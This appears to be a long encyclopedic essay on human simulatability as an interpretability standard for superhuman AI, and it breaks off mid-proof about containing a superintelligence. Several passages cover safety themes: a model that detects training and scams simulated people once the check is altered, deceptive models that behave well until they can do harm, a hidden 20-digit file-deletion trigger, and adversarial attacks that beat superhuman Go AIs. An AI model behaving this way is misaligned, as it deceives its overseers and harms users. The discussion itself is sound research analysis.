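# Can human simulatability remain a standard for understanding superhuman AI models?

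## What it means for a person to simulate a model

Human simulatability is a test of how well a person understands an artificial intelligence model, judged by how well they can work out or predict its outputs. A model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as a diagnosis. The test comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that studies how models arrive at their outputs, and its purpose is to help people catch failures that ordinary testing misses. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Someone who can predict the system's outputs has some chance of seeing a failure before it happens.

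Working out a model's output differs somewhat from predicting it, though, and the literature has a strict and a looser version of the test.

### Following every calculation

The strict version of simulation comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Researchers at the time were calling models interpretable, usually without explaining what they meant, and Lipton set out the possible meanings. One was that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. To meet this standard, a person given the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) must be able to "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction" in reasonable time. A person can easily do this for a credit score that adds up five weighted facts about an applicant, but not for one with fifty thousand weights, even though no single step is harder.

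Lipton noted that simulatability may depend on either the total size of a model or the computation needed for a single output. These can differ greatly in a decision tree, which is a branching set of yes-or-no questions with an answer at the end of each branch. A tree twenty questions deep can have over a million end points, too many for anyone to take in, but any one case passes through at most twenty questions. A person might therefore be able to follow each decision a model makes without being able to understand the whole model.

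Lipton also conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thought that the limits of human cognition also limit the range of reasonable times, which might span only several orders of magnitude. (A minute and a month differ by a factor of about forty thousand.) A model's type therefore isn't enough to make it simulatable. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) likewise count a single perceptron, a neural network with just one unit, as simulatable, but exclude systems with too many rules, however simple the rules are.

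Lipton warned that some arguments against black boxes would seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks.

### Predicting the output by any route

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed judging a model's interpretability by testing people instead of examining the model. They complained that claims of interpretability rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they wanted experiments that could settle such claims. Two of the experiments they proposed are still used. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output.

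Neither task requires a person to step through the model's calculations. They may rely on the explanation, earlier examples or a hunch, and a correct answer gets the same score. Both tasks therefore test behavioural prediction, which means saying what the model will output, by any method, without running it. Anyone who can carry out a strict simulation can also predict the output, but many people could predict an output without knowing how the model computed it.

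Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the counterfactual task into the form that most later work uses. Participants saw an input, the model's output for it and an edited version of the input, then predicted the output for the edited version. Hase and Bansal supplied the edit instead of asking participants to invent one because creative answers are hard to collect in bulk. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still defines the two tasks in this way. An example from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, illustrates the task's purpose. A model assesses two patients for heart disease and gives different answers, although their records differ only in age. Someone who had understood the model's criteria from the first patient should have predicted the change.

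### Measuring what an explanation adds

A raw score on these tasks can overstate how well a participant understands the model. One of Hase and Bansal's models classified film reviews as positive or negative with about 81% accuracy. A participant who read reviews well but knew nothing about the model could have predicted its output 81% of the time by giving the true answer. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced the test items, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs in each category, so that giving the true answer would score 50%. They also separated the reviews used to test participants from those that came with explanations, because some explanation methods show the model's predicted probability, which participants could read off.

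People can also learn to predict a model by watching its outputs. In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. Across both kinds of test, first-round accuracy was already about 63% on film reviews and 71% on predicting people's incomes from census records. An experimenter who looked only at the second round would have credited the explanations with that accuracy too. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations alone, which is nearly right, though a second look at the same examples might also help a little.

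The difference between the two rounds is the simulatability gain:

$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}$

Mayne and colleagues add a correction. If the predictor (whoever does the predicting) is already right nine times in ten, no explanation can add more than ten points, so they divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$\text{normalized gain} = \dfrac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$

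Normalized gain is the fraction of a predictor's errors that an explanation removes. If an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, it gains 10 of a possible 40 points, so the normalized gain is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. A rise from 90% to 92.5% also gives 0.25, although accuracy improves by only 2.5 points. A value of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made predictions less accurate. As Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, the measure is unstable when the baseline is high. From a baseline of 98%, a two-point drop gives a normalized gain of −1.

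Explanations that leak the answer cause another distortion. If the text ends with "so the applicant should be refused", the predictor can copy the output without learning anything about the model. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) handles this by checking whether a predictor can name the output from the explanation alone, then sorting the cases into leaking and non-leaking groups. It computes the gain within each group and averages the two gains with equal weight.

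*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scores explanations without subtracting a baseline. Annotators judge whether a model's explanation implies a particular answer to an edited question, and the score is the share of implied answers that match the model's output. This measures whether the explanation agrees with the model's behaviour, but not whether people would have guessed the output without the explanation.

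The gain in accuracy measures how much an explanation helps a person predict a model's outputs, which is different from how well the person understands the model. Somebody who predicts 95% of outputs correctly both before and after reading the explanation has a gain of zero, but evidently already understands much of the model's behavior. Judging whether people understand a model therefore requires the level of accuracy as well as the change in it. It also requires knowing who made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues' experiments used language models in place of people, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of running human studies at scale.

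### Two ways a model can outrun people

Researchers developed these tests with small models. Hase and Bansal's network for predicting incomes had two hidden layers of fifty units each. Current models have surpassed people, which can mean either that they correctly answer questions people get wrong or can't answer, or that they do more computation than people can trace, regardless of how good their answers are.

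A pocket calculator can get through more arithmetic in an hour than its owner could follow in a week, and nobody finds it mysterious. The owner knows what multiplication is and could check any one answer on paper. (The calculator also beats its owner at arithmetic, but only by being quick and never slipping.)

The opposite case, a model that outperforms people but that they can still trace, is at least conceivable. The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* denies this, arguing that a model people can simulate in Lipton's sense must be at or below human level, since otherwise a person could beat it just by going through its steps. A commenter replied that training might find a radically simple rule that nobody had thought of, which people could easily step through even though it did better than anything they had managed before. The reply seems right, at least for such a rule,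 and it means that "human level" has to refer to people who have not yet seen the rule. The commenter added that deep learning, the technique behind current models, doesn't work like this.

For cases like the calculator, the post suggests a weaker standard: a person who had studied the procedure for a few hours could then carry it out with a pen and blank paper, however long that took. Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses moves in a game by exploring many possible continuations, meets this standard because the person would know what to do next, even though the work might take ages. A large neural network fails because nobody could memorise its parameters, and the person couldn't run it without them.

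By late 2026, general-purpose models had surpassed people in both senses on many tasks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which a world expert could typically finish in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write scripts but got no human hints, solved 49 correctly. On several problems, the evaluators first marked Astra wrong and then found the mistake was in the expert's solution. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculation.

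By their figures, Astra processed about 37 million tokens (word fragments) on the 50 problems, or about 750,000 per problem, most of them from text it had already processed and was reading again. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a weaker model, processed about a billion and solved 27. The model that performed worse therefore left far more to trace, which is a good reason to keep the two senses separate. Token counts also understate what strict simulation would involve, because a model does a new round of calculation with its parameters for every token it writes.

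In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that Claude had far surpassed him in the final stages and that he did not yet understand all the arguments. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that colleagues at Anthropic had a version of about 76,000 lines within five days, though that version is not easy to understand either. Following the computation that Claude used to produce the proof would be a separate and much larger task than following the proof itself.

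A superhuman model is one that outperforms the best people at a particular task, and it may be mediocre at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Chandra and colleagues think, from experience rather than measurement, that agents still lack a physicist's taste in choosing problems.

### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

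Hase and Bansal write that they value simulatability because it indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. Whether it does matters little for a film-review classifier but a great deal for superhuman models. Being able to predict a model's outputs might be necessary for understanding the model, sufficient for understanding it, or only evidence of understanding.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that being able to predict something is not sufficient for understanding it. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between past observations. Johannes Kepler derived its position from an elliptical orbit and three laws of motion, and so understood more. A person who learned to predict a model's outputs intuitively by watching ten thousand of them would be in Brahe's position.

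Being able to simulate a machine may not be necessary for understanding it. If a calculator worked through a million multiplications in a row, its owner could not predict the final digits in any reasonable time, yet would understand perfectly well what it was doing. Someone who thinks simulatability is necessary can reply that the owner can still predict other things, such as the rough size of the result. The answer then depends largely on what a person has to predict. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) requires less than predicting the model's whole behaviour. If a model has taught somebody a superhuman chess concept, the test is whether that person can recognise the concept in new positions.

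The evidential reading is the most modest. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes prediction as one component of understanding, not a full account of what is in a person's head. It still uses prediction to measure understanding, in a task where participants had no background knowledge to rely on, and assumes that nobody could beat chance there without some grasp of the model's rule. On this reading, a correct prediction is stronger evidence of understanding when there are fewer other ways to arrive at it.

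Researchers and commentators disagree about whether human simulatability can remain a standard for understanding superhuman models. Some think it can't, either because nobody can predict a system more capable than themselves or because large models compute too much for people to follow. A second group would still strictly require prediction. A third would accept partial prediction, like that of the calculator's owner, and a fourth would have other AI systems make the predictions or help people make them.

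## The view that people cannot predict a system more capable than themselves

The simplest reason to think that people cannot simulate superhuman models has nothing to do with how large those models are. Anyone who could predict every move of a better player could make the same moves, and so would play just as well. Writers on AI safety call this Vinge's principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who met the problem when he tried to write about minds greater than his own. (An editor told him that nobody could write such a story.)

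Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose a person can name, in any position, the exact move that Deep Blue will make.
2. That person can then play the same move.
3. By doing so on every turn, the person plays chess as well as Deep Blue.
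4. But Deep Blue plays better than the person.
5. So the person cannot name Deep Blue's move in every position.

Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its moves, because if they could have predicted them all, the program would have played no better than they did.

The second step works because anyone who can name a chess move can play it. The same goes for any model whose output is an answer. Someone who could predict every diagnosis of a superhuman medical model could give those diagnoses to patients and be as good a diagnostician as the model. Weightlifting is different because anyone can predict that the champion will lift the bar, but making that prediction doesn't make them any stronger.

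Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what such a system will do, even if they know its ultimate goals.

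The proof is valid if being as smart as a system just means being able to make the same decisions, but it shows only that a person can't predict every decision. It does not rule out predicting all but one. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict better than chance. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, which may be true but doesn't follow from the proof.

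### Knowing the result without knowing the move

Deep Blue's programmers didn't know its next move, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed. Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty" in its article of that name. As a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result.

This may seem odd, since the result of a game depends only on the moves. Arbital explains it with an imaginary opponent. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns, its human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. Even giving each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 will be played. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities the person has just written down. The person has the same beliefs about either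 opponent's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance of beating RandomBlue.

The difference shows when a move comes as a surprise. Say the person gives 60% to a capture and 1% to a quiet knight retreat, and the opponent retreats the knight. Deep Blue plays whichever move it rates highest, so if $EU$ stands for its estimate of its chance of winning after a move, then

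$EU[\text{retreat}] > EU[\text{capture}]$

Either the capture was worse than it looked or the retreat was better. Since the retreat also beat every other legal move, it is more likely a strong move that the person missed, and the person should now expect a worse result. If RandomBlue retreats the knight, the move is a random pick that had a one-in-a-hundred chance. The person had good reason to think the move weak and should now expect to win sooner.

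The person's 60% reflects ignorance about which move is best. Deep Blue plays the move its search rates best, while RandomBlue's choice depends only on the person's ignorance. The effect builds up over a game. If the person gives 50% to the move Deep Blue would play on each turn, the chance that RandomBlue plays 40 such moves in a row is $(1/2)^{40}$, or less than one in a trillion. As Arbital points out, the beliefs can diverge like this only because the person can't work out all the consequences of each position. With unlimited computing power, the person wouldn't need probabilities.

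This person would on average get the same mark for both opponents on a forward simulation test that scored only predicted moves, so the test would not measure the most useful thing the person knows about Deep Blue. But that knowledge depends on knowing Deep Blue's goal. Yampolskiy notes that in most real-world cases people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. Arbital suggests that if a system's past actions have all led to one kind of result, that result may be its goal, and people can expect more of it.

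### What the argument needs

Vinge's principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach. In tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly, so even the best possible program can only draw, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, likewise grants that people can verify and fully explain a fixed tic-tac-toe program. (Even here, exact prediction could fail when two moves are equally good.)

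Few interesting domains are that small. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, normally 19×19, to surround territory and capture each other's stones. David Wu, who developed the Go program KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the largest board anyone has rigorously solved is about 5×5. People had been working out lines of play on the 7×7 board since at least the 1990s. KataGo confirmed many of those lines, but also found a surprising move, several moves deep, that seems to gain Black a point.

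The argument also needs a time limit. A reader of Arbital's entry on the principle objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. This seems right, so the fourth step should say that Deep Blue plays better than the person in the same amount of time. With unlimited time, the person would play exactly as well as Deep Blue, and there would be no contradiction.

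Arbital's wording also rules out help from machines. A person could see Deep Blue's move in advance by running a second copy of it, but that doesn't count as behavioural prediction. Predictions from another AI system that had learned to predict Deep Blue would count, but the person wouldn't be making them alone.

An explanation, by contrast, can make the person more capable. The fourth step compares Deep Blue with people as they are now. Someone who had learned from an explanation might play better than anyone did before, much as people could follow a simple superhuman rule once they had seen it. Chess grandmasters have picked up some ideas from AlphaZero, a later program, in roughly this way. It is unclear how much explanations can teach people. In an example from Arbital, people in the 11th century are shown a sketch of an air conditioner and don't recognise it as a way to cool a house,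 because they lack the necessary physics. But in the example nobody explains the sketch or runs the machine. After feeling the cold air once, they could presumably predict it the next time.

A short list of options can undermine the second step. If an experimenter offers four candidate moves, one of which is Deep Blue's, a person might recognise the right one even if they couldn't have found it alone. That wouldn't make the person as good as Deep Blue, because players don't get such lists during a game. This problem doesn't arise when the short list is part of the task, as with a model that approves or refuses loans. People who do that job have the same two options, so anyone who could predict all of a superhuman model's decisions would decide as well as it does, although a coin toss would predict half of them.

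The argument doesn't apply to coarser questions, such as who will win, because knowing that Deep Blue will win doesn't tell anyone how to play. People disagree about whether such predictions are enough for a standard of understanding.

A model's unpredictability also does not imply that it is smarter than people. Arbital notes that a system could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, because it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

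### Predicting how a stronger player fails

The point of simulating a model is largely to foresee its failures, and a weaker player may be able to foresee a stronger one's mistakes. Go is a well-studied case. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, said in July 2026 that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

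Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, which they estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best people. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

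Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people beat several other Go programs the same way.

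Pelrine had learned to predict that KataGo would not try to save the ring until it was too late, and his judgement of those positions was better than KataGo's own estimate. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, because KataGo is the stronger player overall but Pelrine is stronger in positions with a ring, where he made his predictions. It does show a danger in Vingean uncertainty. By the reasoning in the Deep Blue example, a spectator who saw KataGo ignore a threatened ring should have concluded that its search had found something better, when KataGo was actually blundering.

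In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on positions with rings to remove the weakness, and the original adversary stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version searching 4,096 steps per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that retrained adversaries could still beat later versions. One won 65% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023. Another won 56% against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.

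They also tried nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 steps per move. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People see little difference between the variations and can defend against one about as easily as another, but training KataGo on some of them didn't protect it against the rest. A person who understands the ring attack can therefore predict KataGo's failures in positions that are new to both.

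Later work has reduced the problem without removing it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added transformer blocks, which can relate distant parts of the board, to a Go network. On 24 of the original adversary's games, this cut their measure of the attack's success from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement, but they tested it on a fixed set of games, and retrained adversaries have broken the other defences.

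In the Go Magic interview, which was online by April 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for training to cover them all. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, and *Transformers are here*, a note from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The switch is weak evidence that the problem is solved, because ring attacks also beat a transformer-based Go program that Tseng and colleagues built.

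Pelrine's prediction has therefore become less reliable. In 2022 a player could count on KataGo to mishandle a ring, but today a player would have to find one of the configurations it still mishandles. Anything people learn about a model's failures can go out of date when its developers retrain it.

People have also got better at predicting KataGo's good moves. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin beat it 2–1 in July 2026 after months of studying it, with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. In the second game KataGo opened with a notoriously complicated standard sequence, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in *Go Lives* that Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo itself. For that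 stretch of the game, a person could match a superhuman player move for move because he had already learned the moves from it.

Shin's first game went worse. According to Morse, KataGo made a strange third move, which Shin took as a sign that it would play to exploit him instead of looking for the best moves. He became too defensive, then too aggressive, and lost. Morse also said the organisers had turned down some settings KataGo uses in handicap games. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently, even with two stones.

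### How many predictions have to fail

A short calculation shows what Vinge's principle implies for a forward simulation score. Suppose a model gets 95 cases out of 100 right and the best that an unaided person can do is 85. Whenever the model is right and the person correctly predicts its output, the person's prediction is also the right answer. Someone who predicted all 95 of the model's correct outputs would therefore have 95 right answers, ten more than anyone can get. At least ten of the predictions must be wrong. In general,

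$\text{share of outputs mispredicted} \geq \text{model's accuracy} - \text{person's best accuracy}$

When people are better at the task than the model, as they probably were with Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier, the right-hand side is negative and the principle sets no limit. If the model is ten points more accurate than people, they could still predict up to 90% of its answers, which most experimenters would consider a very good score. But if a model solves 98% of a set of problems and people can solve only 20%, people can predict at most 22% of its answers unaided, so exact prediction is unworkable as a standard for that task. An explanation could raise the limit only by making people better at the task or by revealing the answer.

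In a game, a few mispredictions can matter a lot even when overall accuracy is high. Someone who predicted 95% of Deep Blue's moves would miss about two in a 40-move game, and either could decide the result.

The calculation requires mispredictions only on cases the model gets right. Vinge's principle allows a person to foresee every one of the model's mistakes, which are what the test is supposed to catch. But those mistakes can be hard to find. Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before their adversary did. Training that adversary took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, though amateurs easily learn to see the weakness it exposed.

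## The view that large models compute too much for people to follow

A dense neural network, which uses all its parameters for every token it writes, does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. With 100 billion parameters, that is about 200 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second without a break would need more than 6,300 years to reproduce a single token. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, but even a tenth of these operations would take over 600 years.

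The person would need far longer to follow a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning would take them 63 million years. If an agent worked for hours and wrote a million tokens, following it would take them 6.3 billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. These figures exclude the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows as the text gets longer.

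Lipton thought that reasonable time might span several orders of magnitude, but doing this arithmetic by hand would take too long even by that standard. Dividing the work wouldn't help, because although all eight billion people alive could together do one token's arithmetic in about 25 seconds if nobody had to wait for anyone else's result, none of them would have followed the computation. So no person can strictly simulate a large model. Unlike Vinge's principle, this holds however well the model does its task.

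### What people lose when they cannot check the steps

Philosophers of science had already encountered processes too long for anyone to follow in computer simulations, of the climate for example. Paul Humphreys called such processes epistemically opaque. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) quotes his definition, under which a process is opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, applies the idea to AI and adds a time limit, so that a process is opaque if whoever is responsible for a decision can't survey the steps in time.

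Beisbart objects that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant. If a run of a climate simulation counts as a few large calculations, scientists can know the result of each one, and the simulation isn't opaque. If every addition counts separately, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that they all matter. The same question applies to large language models. Nobody can go through 200 billion operations, but that would matter less if the operations could be grouped into a few hundred steps that a person could understand. Much interpretability research is a search for such groupings.

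Beisbart also discusses a clearer definition from Durán and Formanek, under which a process is opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. For a climate simulation, "correct" means that the output follows from the scientists' equations, so anyone who could check every step would know that the computer had solved them properly. Nobody has written down equations that a language model is supposed to solve, so it can do every multiplication correctly and still misdiagnose a patient. A person who spent 6,300 years working through the calculation by hand would know the model's next token, but perhaps not why the model produced it or whether it was right.

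The arithmetic doesn't rule out shortcuts, however. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion would take more than 30 years at one addition a second, but anyone who knows that the sum is $n(n+1)/2$ can work it out in a minute or two. Behavioural prediction allows shortcuts of any kind, so the case against it must include a reason to think that large models don't have any.

### Explanations simpler than the model

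Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler model that a person can use to predict the original. Rao measures the complexity of a model $f$ by its Kolmogorov complexity, $K(f)$, which is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as $f$ on every input. The Complexity Gap Theorem is that for any explanation $g$,

$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$

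where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the kind of computer running the programs. The proof is short. Suppose that $g$ matched $f$ on every input. The shortest program for $g$ would then also be a program for $f$. But it is shorter than the shortest program for $f$, which is impossible.

If people can absorb explanations only up to a certain length, no explanation they can absorb will perfectly predict a model much more complex than that. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that the parameters of today's advanced models fill terabytes, while a paragraph of explanation takes up less than a kilobyte. File size is only an upper limit on $K(f)$, which nobody can compute in general. A shorter program might do exactly the same job, but it would be very surprising if that program were a paragraph long.

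The theorem concerns the length of a description, not running time. A few lines can perfectly describe a calculator's million multiplications, however long they would take by hand. People might therefore be unable to simulate a model because its description is too long, because running it by hand would take too long, or both.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem guarantees only one wrong prediction and doesn't identify the input. An explanation could fail on one input in a trillion or on half of them. Rao has a stronger result for functions that assign yes or no to each input at random, where any explanation much shorter than the full list of outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. (Rao states this for explanations almost as long as the list, but the proof works only up to about 18% of its length.) Useful models are nothing like these functions, because examples of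 a random function contain no pattern to learn.

Rao also concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error together. Rao's proof assumes that the unavoidable error grows with the model's complexity. But the bound it relies on is the smallest possible mistake on a single input, which needn't grow. The argument rules out perfect explanations and still allows ones that are almost always right.

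Whether "almost always" is good enough depends on which inputs the explanation gets wrong. If an explanation of a loan model fails only for applicants aged 200, the failure doesn't matter to the bank, because it will never have such an applicant. Rao allows for this by defining explanations for a purpose, which need to be accurate only on the inputs relevant to that purpose. Explanations that cover only inputs close to one case can be shorter still. Real inputs also tend to vary in fewer ways than they could. In Rao's example, each input has 1,000 numbers, but the data lie close to a surface with only 10 dimensions. The length of an explanation then grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000, provided that small changes to the input make only small changes to the output.

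The mistakes could equally fall in the worst places. AI Frontiers argues that compressing a model loses the rare cases, which are often where the risks arise. Suppose a model deletes the user's files whenever its input contains a certain 20-digit code, and otherwise behaves well. An explanation that left out the code would be right about almost every input but wrong about the ones that matter most. Including the code would add only about 66 bits to the explanation, because $\log_2 10^{20} \approx 66$. The obstacle is therefore finding the code, not the length of an explanation that includes it.

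### Whether anything is faster than running the model

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method gives its result faster than carrying out every step. The Earth's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a million years without simulating all the days in between. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that trained neural networks are typically irreducible, so people can trace what a network does but can't expect a general explanation of why it works.

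The evidence comes from toy systems. Wolfram set up grids of cells, each of which turned black or white according to one of two simple rules. He then repeatedly switched one cell's rule at random, discarding any change that made the result worse. When the goal was a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps, this search found many grids that worked, most of them too complicated to understand. Wolfram infers that training picks up whatever computation achieves the goal. A system that people can understand must be reducible, and so cannot use the full power of computation.

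But Wolfram also found a simple solution to the same problem, by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place. The search normally misses this solution. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training tends to produce solutions people can't understand, but it doesn't show that the task requires them.

The general claim is also not settled enough to support the argument. According to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Wolfram only conjectured that most such computations have no shortcut. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) remarks that Wolfram doesn't seem to specify whether shortcuts don't exist or are just unknown. Some processes are slow only because of the machine's design. In an example from *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), a simple computer with one memory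 tape needs about $l^2$ steps to check whether a string of $l$ letters reads the same backwards, but one with two tapes needs about $l$.

Large networks seem to have some slack of this kind. AI Frontiers notes that they often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. But slack won't help people much, because even a shortcut a thousand times faster than the model, which would disprove irreducibility, would leave a person with more than six years of work per token.

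Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, applied irreducibility to AI safety. Park assumes that ecosystems and brains are irreducible, because their many parts interact in ways that keep creating new situations, and that large neural networks acting in the world will be like them. If so, the best way to predict what an advanced AI agent will do in an environment is to run it there. Park concludes that studying a model's circuits (small groups of connected units) is unlikely to give reliable predictions in time to be useful. Simplified models can give reliable predictions, but only about a limited range of things. For example, ecologists can roughly predict the mix of species in a forest, but not which tree will fill a gap in its canopy.

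Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, agreed in reply to Park that nobody will predict in detail what such a system does without running it. But some facts about its internals may be easy to discover and still support important coarse predictions. Jenner imagines that researchers find a computation that seems to check whether a model is still in training. They alter the result of the check, and the model starts trying to scam simulated people for money. They would then have good reason to expect bad behaviour after release, without having predicted any particular action. Jenner admits that the story is unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility doesn't rule it out. Similarly, someone who found that an unfamiliar chess program searches many lines of play and rates winning positions highly could guess that it plays well before seeing a game.

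Park replied that researchers would have to be extremely lucky to find such facts quickly, and preferred to test dangerous systems in secure conditions, as virologists do with viruses. Jenner answered that a deceptive model might behave well until it had a real chance to do harm, so testing alone would be either uninformative or dangerous. Park's main cautionary example was the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up. Other commenters pointed out that researchers can read every number inside a neural network exactly and rerun the network as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain.

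Jenner seems to have the stronger argument here. Another commenter noted that people would presumably count as irreducible too, yet much of what someone does can be predicted from their goals and habits. But Jenner's reply works best for dangers that researchers can find by examining a model's internals, and one critic noted that some harm may come from the way a system and the world affect each other over a long time.

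Israeli and Goldenfeld (2003) give Jenner some mathematical support in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They studied cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule to predict the blocks without tracking the cells inside. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. One of the 240, rule 146, produces patterns that look random, but a very simple rule predicts its blocks exactly if each block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black.

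But nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that they knew of with such a proof, and they found a simple prediction for it: a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the start. This prediction is correct but not useful. Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, but warns that these may have nothing to do with what people care about. Jenner's reply depends on facts that are both important and easy to compute, and only research on actual models can show how many there are.

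### Whether any procedure can tell if a program is harmful

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that some predictions are impossible however much time is available. They start from the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program at all, and that at least one operation available to it would harm people. The proof then goes as follows:

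1. Suppose that a checker can always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ and, if $T$ ever stops, harms people.
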